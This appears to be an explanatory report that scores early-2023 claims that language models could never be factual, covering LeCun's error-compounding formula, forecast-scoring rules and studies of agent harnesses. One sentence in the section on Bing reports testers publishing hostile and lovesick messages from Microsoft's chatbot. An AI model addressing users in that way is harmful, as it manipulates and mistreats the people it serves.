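# Early-2023 Claims About the Limits of Language Models, Scored

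## The language models of early 2023 and what was said of them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, and a chatbot lets people converse with one. OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within days. Its fluency surprised them, and so did the number of falsehoods it stated as confidently as facts. From December 2022 to August 2023, linguists, computer scientists, journalists and company executives argued in public about whether these faults were temporary. Some said the methods behind ChatGPT could never produce a system that was reliably factual, well-behaved or useful. Others said only that nobody had built such a system yet, or told people to be careful.

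### How the chatbots worked

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across a large part of the public internet. GPT-3, the model family ChatGPT descended from, had 175 billion parameters.

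To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and predicts again from the longer text. Engineers call this process autoregressive. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, described it in *What Will Transformers Transform?* in March 2023. He noted that the model chooses with some randomness among the good candidates, which is why the same question could get different answers on different days.

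No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. A false sentence built like a true one can be almost as probable, and Axios' *What ChatGPT can't do* (2023) said the model had no yardstick for accuracy. Prediction also did not teach a model to abstain, meaning to reply that it does not know. Yilun Du, an MIT researcher, told the Washington Post this about the training of the time (De Vynck, 2023, *ChatGPT 'hallucinates.' Some researchers worry it isn't fixable*). The field called the result hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources.

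A network with only this training continues text, and may follow a question with something other than an answer. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, training on human feedback, which it described in its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model to imitate them. The trainers then ranked several alternative replies to the same message. OpenAI used those rankings to train another network, the reward model, to estimate how highly a person would rate a reply. Over several rounds, the company adjusted the chatbot towards replies that scored well. The launch post compared ChatGPT with InstructGPT, a sibling model trained by nearly the same method. Given a prompt about Christopher Columbus coming to the United States in 2015, InstructGPT cheerfully described the visit, while ChatGPT began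 by noting that Columbus died in 1506.

OpenAI listed plausible but wrong answers as the first of ChatGPT's limitations and gave reasons why they were hard to remove. The feedback stage had no source of truth, because the reward model reflected what people preferred. Training for more caution made the model decline questions that it could answer correctly. Training the model to imitate human replies was also a problem, because the ideal reply depends on the information in the model, and trainers wrote from their own knowledge. A model trained to copy confident answers to questions it lacks the information to answer learns to guess. OpenAI also reported that the model could respond that it did not know an answer, then answer correctly after a slight rewording of the question.

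The first ChatGPT had no web search. Its base model had finished training in early 2022 and contained little information about events after 2021. Whatever ChatGPT wrote about the world came from its fixed parameters and the current conversation.

### From ChatGPT to Bard

Microsoft was the first to follow, presenting a new version of its search engine Bing on 7 February 2023 with a chatbot that could run web searches and summarise the results. A week later the software developer Simon Willison reported that the company's demonstration had been full of errors (Willison 2023, *Bing*). By then testers were also publishing hostile and lovesick messages from the chatbot. Peter Lee of Microsoft later disclosed that Bing had been running on GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, all along, so the public had been using GPT-4 for about five weeks before OpenAI released it under its own name in the week of 13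 March.

Google showed its chatbot, Bard, to testers on 6 February and introduced it to the public on 21 March. Bard ran on LaMDA, a Google language model similar to the one behind ChatGPT. Also in March, OpenAI announced plug-ins for ChatGPT, including a web browser and a tool for running code. OpenAI first released them in a limited test, and the free version of ChatGPT, which most people used, had no web access until 2024.

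### Why doubt was reasonable

The most expensive mistake of the period appeared in an advertisement. On 6 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a blog post with a clip of Bard. According to OPB's *Google’s AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad* (2023), the user in the clip asked for discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. One of Bard's bullet points credited the telescope with the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". Bove (2023) pointed out in *A robot’s $100 billion error* that the Very Large Telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, and that the Webb telescope launched only in 2021. Reuters reported the error, and on 8 February shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell nearly 8% by midday, a loss that headlines put at $100 billion. Google replied that the episode showed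 the need for rigorous testing.

Bard's sentence was only slightly wrong. Payload, a news outlet for the space industry, explained that the Webb telescope had taken the first images of one particular planet, HIP 65426 b, the year before. Bard's text wrongly credited the telescope with the first images of any planet outside the solar system.

Other errors were similar. In a *60 Minutes* broadcast of 16 April, Bard recommended *The Inflation Wars: A Modern History* by Peter Temin. Temin is an MIT economist who has written over a dozen books, but this one does not exist (Daniel, 2023, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says ‘hallucination problems’ still plague A.I. tech*). Bard invented several other titles in the same answer. Brooks needed a technique for programming a Mac with Apple's M1 chip, and ChatGPT gave him a complete, well-written explanation that opened by naming the M1. Every step was correct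 for older Intel Macs but useless on his. He later told an interviewer that language models are good at "saying what an answer should sound like" (quoted in Tangermann, *AI Expert Says ChatGPT Is Way Stupider Than People Realize*).

The people most likely to ask a question are the least able to catch such errors, because they don't already know the subject. By the end of December 2022, Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had temporarily banned computer-generated answers.

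OpenAI shared this doubt. Brooks quoted the company's documentation for GPT-4, which said that the model "maintains a tendency to make up facts" and often does so more convincingly than earlier models. OpenAI's rules forbade customers to use its models for legal or health advice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in Delhi in June 2023 that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers "the least of anybody on Earth". The Associated Press article *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…* (O'Brien, 2023) reported the remark and the laughter that followed.

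### Never, not yet, and be careful

People agreed about the fault, but that did not settle how long it would last. A ceiling claim is a claim that a technology has a limit its makers cannot remove by improving it. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known one on 13 February 2023 in *My unwavering opinion on current (auto-regressive) LLMs* (LeCun, 2023). He allowed that language models were useful as writing aids and predicted that factual, non-toxic and controllable systems would come. "They just won't be auto-regressive LLMs," he added. He was confident about AI in general and applied the limit only to models that generate text token by token.

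Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) described broader limits in *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in the New York Times on 8 March. They wrote of "ineradicable defects" in how such programs reason and use language. Brooks also wrote that "GPT-n cannot reason", where the *n* stands for every later version. His essay was out by 24 March, when the New Savanna blog post *Rodney Brooks sounds a cautionary note about GPTs* (2023) quoted it. He thought the models valuable wherever a person checks the output, and he wrote that he wondered whether a lifetime of watching AI hype had made him a cynic.

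Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, made the most categorical statement. "This isn't fixable," she told O'Brien in an article of 1 August, blaming a mismatch between the technology and its proposed uses. She granted that developers could tune the models to be right more often. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots will never stop making stuff up*, John Loeffler cited her remarks and concluded that future versions might hallucinate less but that "they can't be permanently fixed". His headline credited this to "experts", though Bender was the only one he quoted for it.

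Others shared her view. De Vynck had written in May that most researchers agreed the problem was inherent to language models. But a fault can be inherent in a design and still become rare. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, told O'Brien that a program built to predict the next word will do so wrongly at "some rate". Hardly anyone disputed that, but people disagreed about how low the rate could go and whether that would be good enough.

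A persistence claim, which holds that a fault will still be there in some later system, is more modest and easier to check. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, published seven of them on 25 December 2022 in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He wrote that the next model would impress everyone and that its hallucinations would "still be common". In the same month, *gpt-4 prediction*, by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), forecast that GPT-4 "won't be very useful" for at least a year after its commercial release. The post attributed this mostly to people not yet knowing how to use such models, rather than to errors, and compared OpenAI's products to a nuclear reactor sold with thousands of unlabelled knobs.

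People who sold the technology tended to say that its problems had not yet been solved. Pichai said on *60 Minutes* that no one in the field "has yet solved the hallucination problems", that whether they would be solved was a matter of intense debate, and that he expected his company to make progress. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, a company that sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, told O'Brien that he did not know whether the models would ever be perfect but expected steady improvement. He said his customers even liked the models' inventions because they gave them ideas.

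The third kind of statement gave advice and made no forecast. The earliest came from journalists within a week or so of ChatGPT's release. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected headlines including Mike Pearl's in Mashable, "Need facts? Stay away!", and Ian Bogost's in The Atlantic, which told readers to treat ChatGPT as a toy. Bogost's article was friendlier than its headline. He compared a language model to a synthesizer on which people can play text, in a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *Ian Bogost on ChatGPT* (2022). Adam Rogers, a senior technology correspondent at Insider, was less kind in February, calling chatbots "bullshit engines" in Business Insider's *ChatGPT is a robot con artist, and we’re suckers for trusting it* (2023). A little earlier, the writer Ted Chiang had argued to fellow writers in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*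 (2023) that a blurred copy of unoriginal work is a poor place to start original work.

On 5 April 2023 Willison posted that "we accidentally invented computers that can lie to us" and that nobody could work out how to make them stop. This was a warning to users, though it is easy to mistake for a ceiling claim. Many readers objected that lying requires intent, which a program lacks. Two days later, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, Willison (2023) agreed that the models are "fancy matrix arithmetic" without opinions. He kept the word "lie" because he thought new users would understand the danger at once, while a careful discussion of "hallucination" and "confabulation" would lose them. His favourite example was that the chatbot could invent the contents of a web page from its address.

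In the same post he described the models as "astonishingly useful". In the previous few weeks he had used them to research the design of a programming interface, read temperatures off a video of a thermometer and convert a log file between formats, jobs he would otherwise have skipped for lack of time. He thought it would be unethical not to help other people learn to use them. He also called the falsehoods a "serious bug" that had "so far" resisted every fix. Bender told O'Brien that language models "are designed to make things up". On her account the falsehoods were not a bug, so the two could agree that an answer was false and still disagree about whether such errors would ever be fixed.

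Twelve of the claims, in order of date:

| Speaker | Profession | Date | Claim | Concerns | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Pearl | Journalist, Mashable | 3 Dec 2022 | "Need facts? Stay away!" | Facts | Warning |
| Ian Bogost | Writer, The Atlantic | 7 Dec 2022 | Models are "aesthetic instruments rather than epistemological ones" | Facts, usefulness | Warning |
| nostalgebraist | Blogger | Dec 2022 | GPT-4 "won't be very useful" for at least a year | Usefulness | Not yet |
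| Marcus | Cognitive scientist, entrepreneur | 25 Dec 2022 | GPT-4 will still hallucinate, reason unreliably and be hard to control | Facts, manners, reasoning | Not yet |
| LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | 13 Feb 2023 | Factual, non-toxic, controllable systems will not be autoregressive | Facts, manners | Never, for this design |
| Adam Rogers | Journalist, Insider | Mid-Feb 2023 | Chatbots are "bullshit engines" | Facts | Warning |
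| Chomsky and colleagues | Two linguists and an AI director at a technology company | 8 Mar 2023 | Such programs have "ineradicable defects" | Reasoning, manners | Never |
| Brooks | Roboticist, company founder | Late Mar 2023 | "GPT-n cannot reason" | Reasoning | Never |
| Willison | Software developer | 7 Apr 2023 | "ChatGPT will lie to you" | Facts | Warning |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google | 16 Apr 2023 | No one "has yet solved" hallucination | Facts | Not yet |
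| Emily Bender | Professor of linguistics | 1 Aug 2023 | "This isn't fixable" | Facts | Never |
| John Loeffler | Journalist, TechRadar | Aug 2023 | Hallucinations "can't be permanently fixed" | Facts | Never |

The "never" claims were about different systems. LeCun meant autoregressive models, Chomsky and his co-authors meant "machine learning programs like ChatGPT", and Brooks meant the whole GPT line. LeCun and the Chomsky group wrote before OpenAI had released GPT-4, Brooks within days of its release, and Bender more than four months after it. When LeCun posted his list, Microsoft had already combined a language model with a search engine, a combination he described in the list as "highly non trivial". He did not specify whether a model with a working search engine would still count as the kind of system he meant.

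## How to score a claim that something can never be done

LeCun kept making his claim after February 2023, in shorter form. On a slide for a University of Washington lecture, LeCun (2024) wrote that autoregressive language models were "doomed" and "cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." Two people who read the slide the same way can look at the same chatbot in December 2026 and disagree about whether it proves him wrong. Before scoring the claim, they have to agree on which technology it covers, what level of performance it rules out and by what date, and how sure LeCun was.

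### From a sentence to a proposition

LeCun's claim about autoregressive models has two readings. The narrow reading covers only chatbots of the 2023 kind, trained on next-token prediction and human feedback, with no search engine, no tools and no long working before an answer. The broad reading covers any system with an autoregressive language model at its core. The choice matters most for reasoning models, which developers train by trial and reward to write out long working before they answer. These models still write one token at a time, so only the broad reading includes them.

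His wording favours the broad reading, but he may have meant the narrow one. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (bitdribble, 2023), a blogger's notes on a talk LeCun gave that May, includes the remark that a planner on top of a language model, or a chain of thought (intermediate steps that the model writes out), can solve the problem. It is unclear whether LeCun said this or the blogger added it. Commenters on the forum LessWrong faced the same ambiguity in a 2023 discussion, *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*. One called LeCun trivially wrong, because a model that writes out an inner monologue can make a mistake and then correct it. If LeCun exempted chains of thought, that observation does not count against his claim. When the two readings lead to different results, a scorer should report both.

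"Factual" is just as loose. It could mean that a system never states a falsehood, that it errs no more often than a careful person with good reference works, or only that it makes fewer errors than the ChatGPT of 2022. The second meaning fits LeCun's argument best, because he presumably did not expect the factual systems he foresaw to be flawless, and the third is too low a bar when even Bender allowed for that much improvement. Loeffler's statement that hallucinations "can't be permanently fixed" needs a different standard, because taken literally it stays true as long as models make any errors.

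Of the two main kinds of claim, a ceiling claim never falls due because it has no date, while a persistence claim does. Marcus's forecasts, for example, fell due when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. LeCun also made a dated forecast in the May talk. According to bitdribble, he said that in five years "no one in their right mind will use" autoregressive models. That forecast falls due in May 2028, but a defender could still use the phrase "in their right mind" to discount any remaining users.

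A prediction with a deadline can be marked wrong even if it comes true later. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own forecasts, gives an example from 2018, when it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

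The last step is to turn the claim's confidence into a probability. LeCun called his opinion "unwavering", and "cannot" is a strong word, so a 2% chance that he is wrong is a reasonable translation. With these choices, "cannot be made factual" becomes a claim that other people can check: there is about a 2% chance that any system built around an autoregressive language model will ever answer factual questions as reliably as a careful person with good reference works. The narrow reading has "any chatbot of the 2023 kind" in place of "any system built around an autoregressive language model".

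Four verdicts cover the possible results as of December 2026:

| Verdict | When a claim gets it |
|---|---|
| Refuted | A system that the claim covers has reached the level it ruled out, or a dated forecast has failed |
| Partly right | Some parts of the claim hold and others fail, or it holds on the narrow reading and fails on the broad one |
| Held so far | No such system exists yet, or a dated forecast has come true |
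| Too vague to score | The speaker's words and arguments do not fix a level or a technology that anyone could check |

This report does not score warnings. Pearl's "Need facts? Stay away!" was advice about ChatGPT as it was in December 2022, so the performance of later systems doesn't affect whether it was good advice.

### Why waiting cannot confirm "never"

A claim that something can never be done covers every system anyone might build, so one success refutes it. Failures cannot prove it, because a later attempt might succeed. The success must be at what the claim said was impossible. For example, one correct answer does not make a system factual, because reliability is a rate. A fair test measures that rate on questions the developer did not choose.

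Each year without success makes a claim of "never" more likely to be true. Suppose that a skeptic says "never" and an optimist expects a 20% chance of success each year. If the optimist is right, the probability of four years without success is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the skeptic is right, it is 100%. An observer who began by giving the two equal odds should now give the skeptic about a 71% chance of being right. After ten years without success, that chance would be about 90%, and it would keep rising without ever reaching 100%.

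If the standard is perfection, the asymmetry is reversed, because one false answer disproves perfection and no finite test can prove it. A system that errs once in a thousand answers still has about a 5% chance of answering 3,000 questions in a row correctly. No test can therefore refute a skeptic who means "never perfect", so a scorer has to set the required accuracy before looking at any results. A persistence claim can turn out true or false, and the result is known on a set date.

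### Whether a language model with tools still counts

The boundary of a technology came into dispute in April 2026, when Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, gave that title to Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, and added that it was "NOT a pure LLM" (large language model). He cited leaked source code, which had at its centre a 3,167-line block of ordinary code, mostly IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He concluded that Claude Code was better because it was neurosymbolic, meaning that it combined a neural network with explicit rules, and not because of scaling (larger models and more training data). He had argued for such combinations for 25 years and called the news a "massive vindication". The next day, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he repeated that the approach was only a starting point.

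If Marcus is right, Claude Code's successes do not count against a 2023 claim about pure language models. Many of his readers objected in the comments. One wrote that if checking for swear words made a system neurosymbolic, then so did checking usernames and passwords when people log in to ChatGPT. Another said the combination dated back to 2023, when companies connected chatbots to search. A third agreed that ordinary software around the model explained the improvement, but thought the industry had just built what it needed and that Marcus had not earned the right to declare victory. Marcus replied that he had presented the advance as one important step, with many more to go.

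Researchers have tested part of this by keeping the model fixed and changing the software around it, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. It includes the standing instructions, the tools and the code that selects what the model sees next. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites Anthropic's documentation, which describes Claude Code as the harness and the model as what is inside it.

Some results support Marcus. On *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 everyday digital tasks such as looking things up and planning, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna passed 25 tasks in OpenAI's Codex harness and 10 in the Qwen Code harness. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context, the text it can use at once. Adding code that shortened old tool results and intervened when the model stalled raised the number of programming tasks it solved from 43 to 72 of 169.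 Lewis concluded that evaluators should test the model and harness as one system.

With strong models on coding tasks, though, the harness makes little difference to success. METR is an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Its *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), published two months before Marcus's post, compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. With Claude Opus 4.5 in both, Claude Code did better in 50.7% of random resamplings of the results, so neither harness had a clear advantage.

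Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three harnesses. On 391 coding tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1% in Claude Code and 93.1% in a harness whose only tool was a command line. No harness led consistently, and switching harnesses changed the outcome of about as many tasks as rerunning the same harness did. Switching models mattered far more. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks, depending on the run, while the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 or 11.

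Liu and Han also discuss earlier studies that found gaps of more than 20 points between harnesses. Most of those gaps came from single runs, and in one study a harness scored either 19.1% or 73.4% depending on how completely the researchers had connected it to the test. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found that success rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which compared three open models, the harness explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7%, and the choice of task 32%.

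These results make it hard to credit Claude Code's elaborate rules for its success. They don't show how much tools matter, because ReAct and the command-line harness also let the model run code and see the results, and none of the comparisons included a model that writes one answer and stops. Marcus has a point that a system able to run programs is more than a text predictor, but he was probably wrong about which part of Claude Code makes it succeed.

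A claim about language models can include or exclude systems that use tools, as long as the same rule applies to failures and successes. Someone who counted Bing's errors of February 2023 against language models, even though Bing had a search engine, also has to count the successes of later models with search engines. A skeptic can consistently exclude every system with tools, but the claim then covers a kind of product that OpenAI began to move beyond with its plug-ins in March 2023.

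### Putting a number on "never"

For decades, psychologists have asked people what probabilities they attach to words. The statisticians Mosteller and Youtz pooled 20 such studies, and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) used their figures as a human benchmark. People consistently place "impossible" near zero, but they disagree about "possible", which some place near zero and others near 50%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) gives averages from several studies: 0% for "impossible", 8% for "almost impossible", 11.6% for "very unlikely" and 19.8% for "unlikely".

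Vaguer phrases are nearly useless for scoring. Collins's *Words of estimative probability* reports a survey of 1,700 people in which the middle 90% of answers for "real possibility" ran from 20% to 80%. In Kucharski's quiz of more than 5,000 people, reported in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, "realistic possibility" drew the widest spread of answers, although British officials define it as 40–50%. Some institutions publish scales to prevent this. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists several, including the UN climate panel's, on which "likely" means 66–100%. The skeptics of 2023 did not use any such scale.

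People also sometimes use mild words for strong opinions. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people most often use "unlikely" and "improbable" for outcomes that do not happen at all. When Petridis and colleagues asked 19 language models to translate such words into numbers, most gave these two higher numbers than people do. Scoring claims with those numbers would make skeptics look less skeptical than they were.

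The surveys thus put "impossible" at about zero, and reading "never" as 2% is a small concession to speakers who exaggerate in public. The scoring formulas are another reason to make it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the thing happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*) if the thing happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Lower is better for both.

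| Forecast | Brier, if it happens | Brier, if not | Logarithmic, if it happens | Logarithmic, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| 2% | 0.9604 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |
| 8% | 0.8464 | 0.0064 | 2.53 | 0.08 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

A literal "never" is a forecast of 0%. If the thing is later done, the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset. The Brier score is less severe, but a 2% forecast still scores 0.96 if the thing is done, close to the worst possible score of 1. If the thing hasn't been done, the forecast scores 0.0004. When a claim has no deadline, the 0.96 is final but the 0.0004 is provisional, because the thing may still be done.

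Both rules are strictly proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If an event has a true probability *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected Brier score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) explains that such rules penalise systematic bias as well as imprecision.

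Bold forecasts can score better than cautious ones even when some of them are wrong. Suppose one person gives each of ten events a 2% chance and a more cautious person gives each 30%. If one event happens, the bold forecaster's average Brier score is 0.096 and the cautious one's is 0.13, where lower is better. If two happen, the bold forecaster averages 0.19 and the cautious one 0.17. A skeptic who says "never" about everything, scored as 2%, therefore beats the cautious forecaster as long as fewer than about 16% of the events happen.

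### How scorers go wrong

Quoting only the claims that failed can make skeptics look foolish even when their forecasts were good. Suppose someone gives twenty events a 2% chance each and one of them happens. The average Brier score is 0.048, which is excellent, but a critic who quotes only the failure can report a score of 0.96. Admirers can mislead in the other direction by quoting only the other nineteen. Any list of well-known quotations has this fault to some degree, because people remember predictions that events have made look silly or wise, so the list's failure rate does not measure how accurate skeptics were as a group. It is better to score everything a person forecast in a given document or period, such as all seven of Marcus's predictions from Christmas 2022.

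The choice of questions can distort scores even when nobody is picking failures. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of forecasts about simulated worlds, includes a small model of the problem. Suppose a type of event has a 10% chance on average, and a forecaster who knows only this always answers 10%. A scorer then picks questions so that every level of probability from 0 to 100% appears equally often. The forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is now 1/12 + (0.1 − 0.5)², or about 0.24, above the unavoidable minimum. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores only 1/12, or about 0.08, above it. The informed forecaster does worse because the scorer changed the mix of questions. Scoring only the surprising AI developments of 2023 to 2026 puts people who expected few surprises at the same disadvantage.

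Quoting a claim out of context is a harder error to notice. Notes by bitdribble report LeCun saying that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual", but they also list code generation among the models' uses and include a prediction that software engineering "will be revolutionized". A scorer who quotes only the first remark wrongly suggests that LeCun saw no use for the design he was criticizing.

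If a claim is vague and the speaker's other statements don't settle its meaning, the verdict should be "too vague to score", which should count neither for nor against the speaker. Scorers are tempted to choose the harshest meaning instead. "Doomed", for example, could mean that language models would soon fail, which would be easy to refute. But one commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* took it as hyperbole for the claim that other kinds of machine learning will eventually win, which nobody can refute yet.

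The last trap is grading by how convincing an argument seems. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compared people's ratings of forecasters' written reasoning with the accuracy of the forecasts and found a correlation of only 0.07. Raters gave too much credit for length and a factual style, and too little weight to extreme confidence, which was associated with worse forecasts.

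The State of AI Report guards against this with fixed rules. Each prediction has a named event, a threshold and a deadline, its wording never changes after publication, and a justification accompanies each verdict. The report also acknowledges that its team grades its own predictions, and it warns readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts. Of 69 forecasts, the team graded 33 as hits, 13 as partials and 23 as misses, so its success rate is 48% if partials count for nothing and 57% if they earn half credit.

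## Arguments that errors can never be removed

LeCun's claim that language models "cannot be made factual" was based on a short calculation about how errors add up. From late 2023, computer scientists also proved theorems implying that language models must sometimes state falsehoods. The calculation and the theorems rule out different things, so they are not a single proof that hallucination is inevitable.

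### A small risk at every token

LeCun pictured every text a model could write as a path through a branching tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Let *e* be the probability that the next token steps outside the smaller tree. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If *e*, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) would be correct 37% of the time, and one of 5,000 tokens would be correct 0.7% of the time. According to *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), the success rate halves about every 700 tokens when *e* is 0.1% and every 70 when it is 1%. Halving *e* only doubles the length of answer a model can produce at the same success rate. For 90% of 5,000-token answers to be correct, *e* would have to be about 1 in 47,000.

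In his post of 13 February 2023, he wrote that human feedback could mitigate the models' fabrications but not fix them. The post did not include the formula, which appeared that spring in his slides for a debate at New York University on whether language models need sensory grounding to understand meaning. He explained it in a Twitter thread, preserved on the Japanese Scrapbox page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. He wrote that training could make *e* smaller, "but one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He added that human feedback might also lower *e*, but the model would still produce one token at a time. He proposed a model that would keep the fluency without writing token by token.

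He kept using the slide for years. In *Objective-Driven AI*, his slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, he showed the slide again at New York University on 10 September 2025, adding that the formula holds "assuming independence of errors". Brown University (2026) reported a lecture in which he still called for a new approach, built on systems that predict how the world will change after an action.

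### What the formula takes for granted

The algebra is right, but people dispute whether it describes real models. Miranda lists three assumptions: the error probability is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

Independence matters because nobody can observe *e* for a single answer, only an average over many. Suppose half of all questions are easy and carry no risk of error, and the other half carry a risk of 0.002 per token. The average is 0.001, so the formula gives a 0.7% chance that a 5,000-token answer is correct. But about 50% of answers would be correct, because all the errors fall on the hard half.

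Past mistakes can also make new ones more likely. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model of this effect. With a starting risk of 1% per step and a coefficient of 0.1 for the effect of past errors, the risk at step 20 is about 6%. These numbers are illustrative, since the paper does not fit the model to data. Because the effect starts only after the first mistake, it makes flawed answers worse without making flawless ones rarer.

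Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the constant rate. They separate a small number of "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which grammar and the preceding text nearly determine. If an answer has *k* key tokens, the probability that it is correct is roughly

(1 − *e*_key)ᵏ × (1 − *e*_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the second error rate shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer. They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context.

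Concentrating the errors in a few key tokens helps only if the number of those tokens, *k*, grows more slowly than the answer's length, *n*. If 450 of 5,000 tokens carry all the risk and the average error rate is still 0.001, each key token fails with probability 0.011, and the whole answer is still correct only about 0.7% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that *k* does grow more slowly, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. But they also describe the 9% share of key tokens as stable, and with a stable share *k* grows in proportion to *n*, so the chance of a correct answer still decays exponentially. They acknowledge that nobody has yet measured *k* and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

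### Mistakes that a model corrects

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that a mistake is permanent, which theorists still use. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures an output's distance from a reference answer so that later tokens never undo an earlier error. But people usually count an answer as correct if it contains a wrong step, a correction and then the right result, even though the wrong tokens stay in the text. If LeCun's smaller tree includes such answers, a wrong token need not take the output outside it.

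The commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* counted inner monologue against LeCun because it can make a wrong answer less likely as the text gets longer. A defender of LeCun granted this but argued that training on human text teaches a model to continue human text, and every token the model writes takes it a little further from human text. In the defender's example, a model writing chess commentary sooner or later writes that a queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain that mistake, so the model treats the capture as fact and its later moves stop making sense. The defender thought that fixing this would take a collection of model mistakes followed by corrections, many times bigger than the internet, which would probably never exist.

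Some evidence supports this. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested models on the last digit of a product, which depends only on the last digits of the two numbers being multiplied. Models often got it wrong when they wrote the whole product themselves, and did better when given the correct earlier digits. One explanation in the paper is that a model's internal state represents that the earlier digits are wrong, and the model then continues with the kind of text that contains errors.

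The defender also offered a mathematical version of the argument. If a model's token probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, the probability that a human would write its typical text falls exponentially with length. The post's author replied that this happens with almost any two sources of long text, and that someone imitating another person can make sense without being an exact copy. Later the defender repeated the chess test with GPT-4, which played legal moves for much longer than its predecessor before losing track of the board. The defender became "less and less convinced" that language models were doomed.

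The defender had also said that the problem came from pure imitation, not autoregression, and that a model trained on enough of its own corrected mistakes would stay coherent. Reasoning models get something close to that training. Their practice attempts include their own mistakes and recoveries, and training rewards the attempts that end in the right answer. When a program can check the answers, nobody has to label the errors by hand.

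A small model shows how much recovery changes the arithmetic. Miranda proposes it as a rival to LeCun's formula, to be tested against data. At each token the text is either on track or off track. A text that is on track goes off with probability *e*, and one that is off track returns with probability *r*. In the long run as many texts return as leave, so the share on track settles at

*r* / (*e* + *r*)

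With *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.01, the share is 0.01/0.011, or 91%. It stays there however long the text becomes:

| Length in tokens | On track, no recovery | On track, *r* = 0.001 | On track, *r* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 57% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 50% | 91% |

The long-run share of time on track depends only on the ratio of *r* to *e*, so a model whose recovery rate is a hundred times its error rate is on track 99% of the time.

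This model is too favorable to language models in one way, because an output can be on track at token 5,000 and still contain falsehoods in the first 4,999. These falsehoods hardly matter in working that nobody reads, but they matter a good deal in a report, where a false sentence on the first page stays there.

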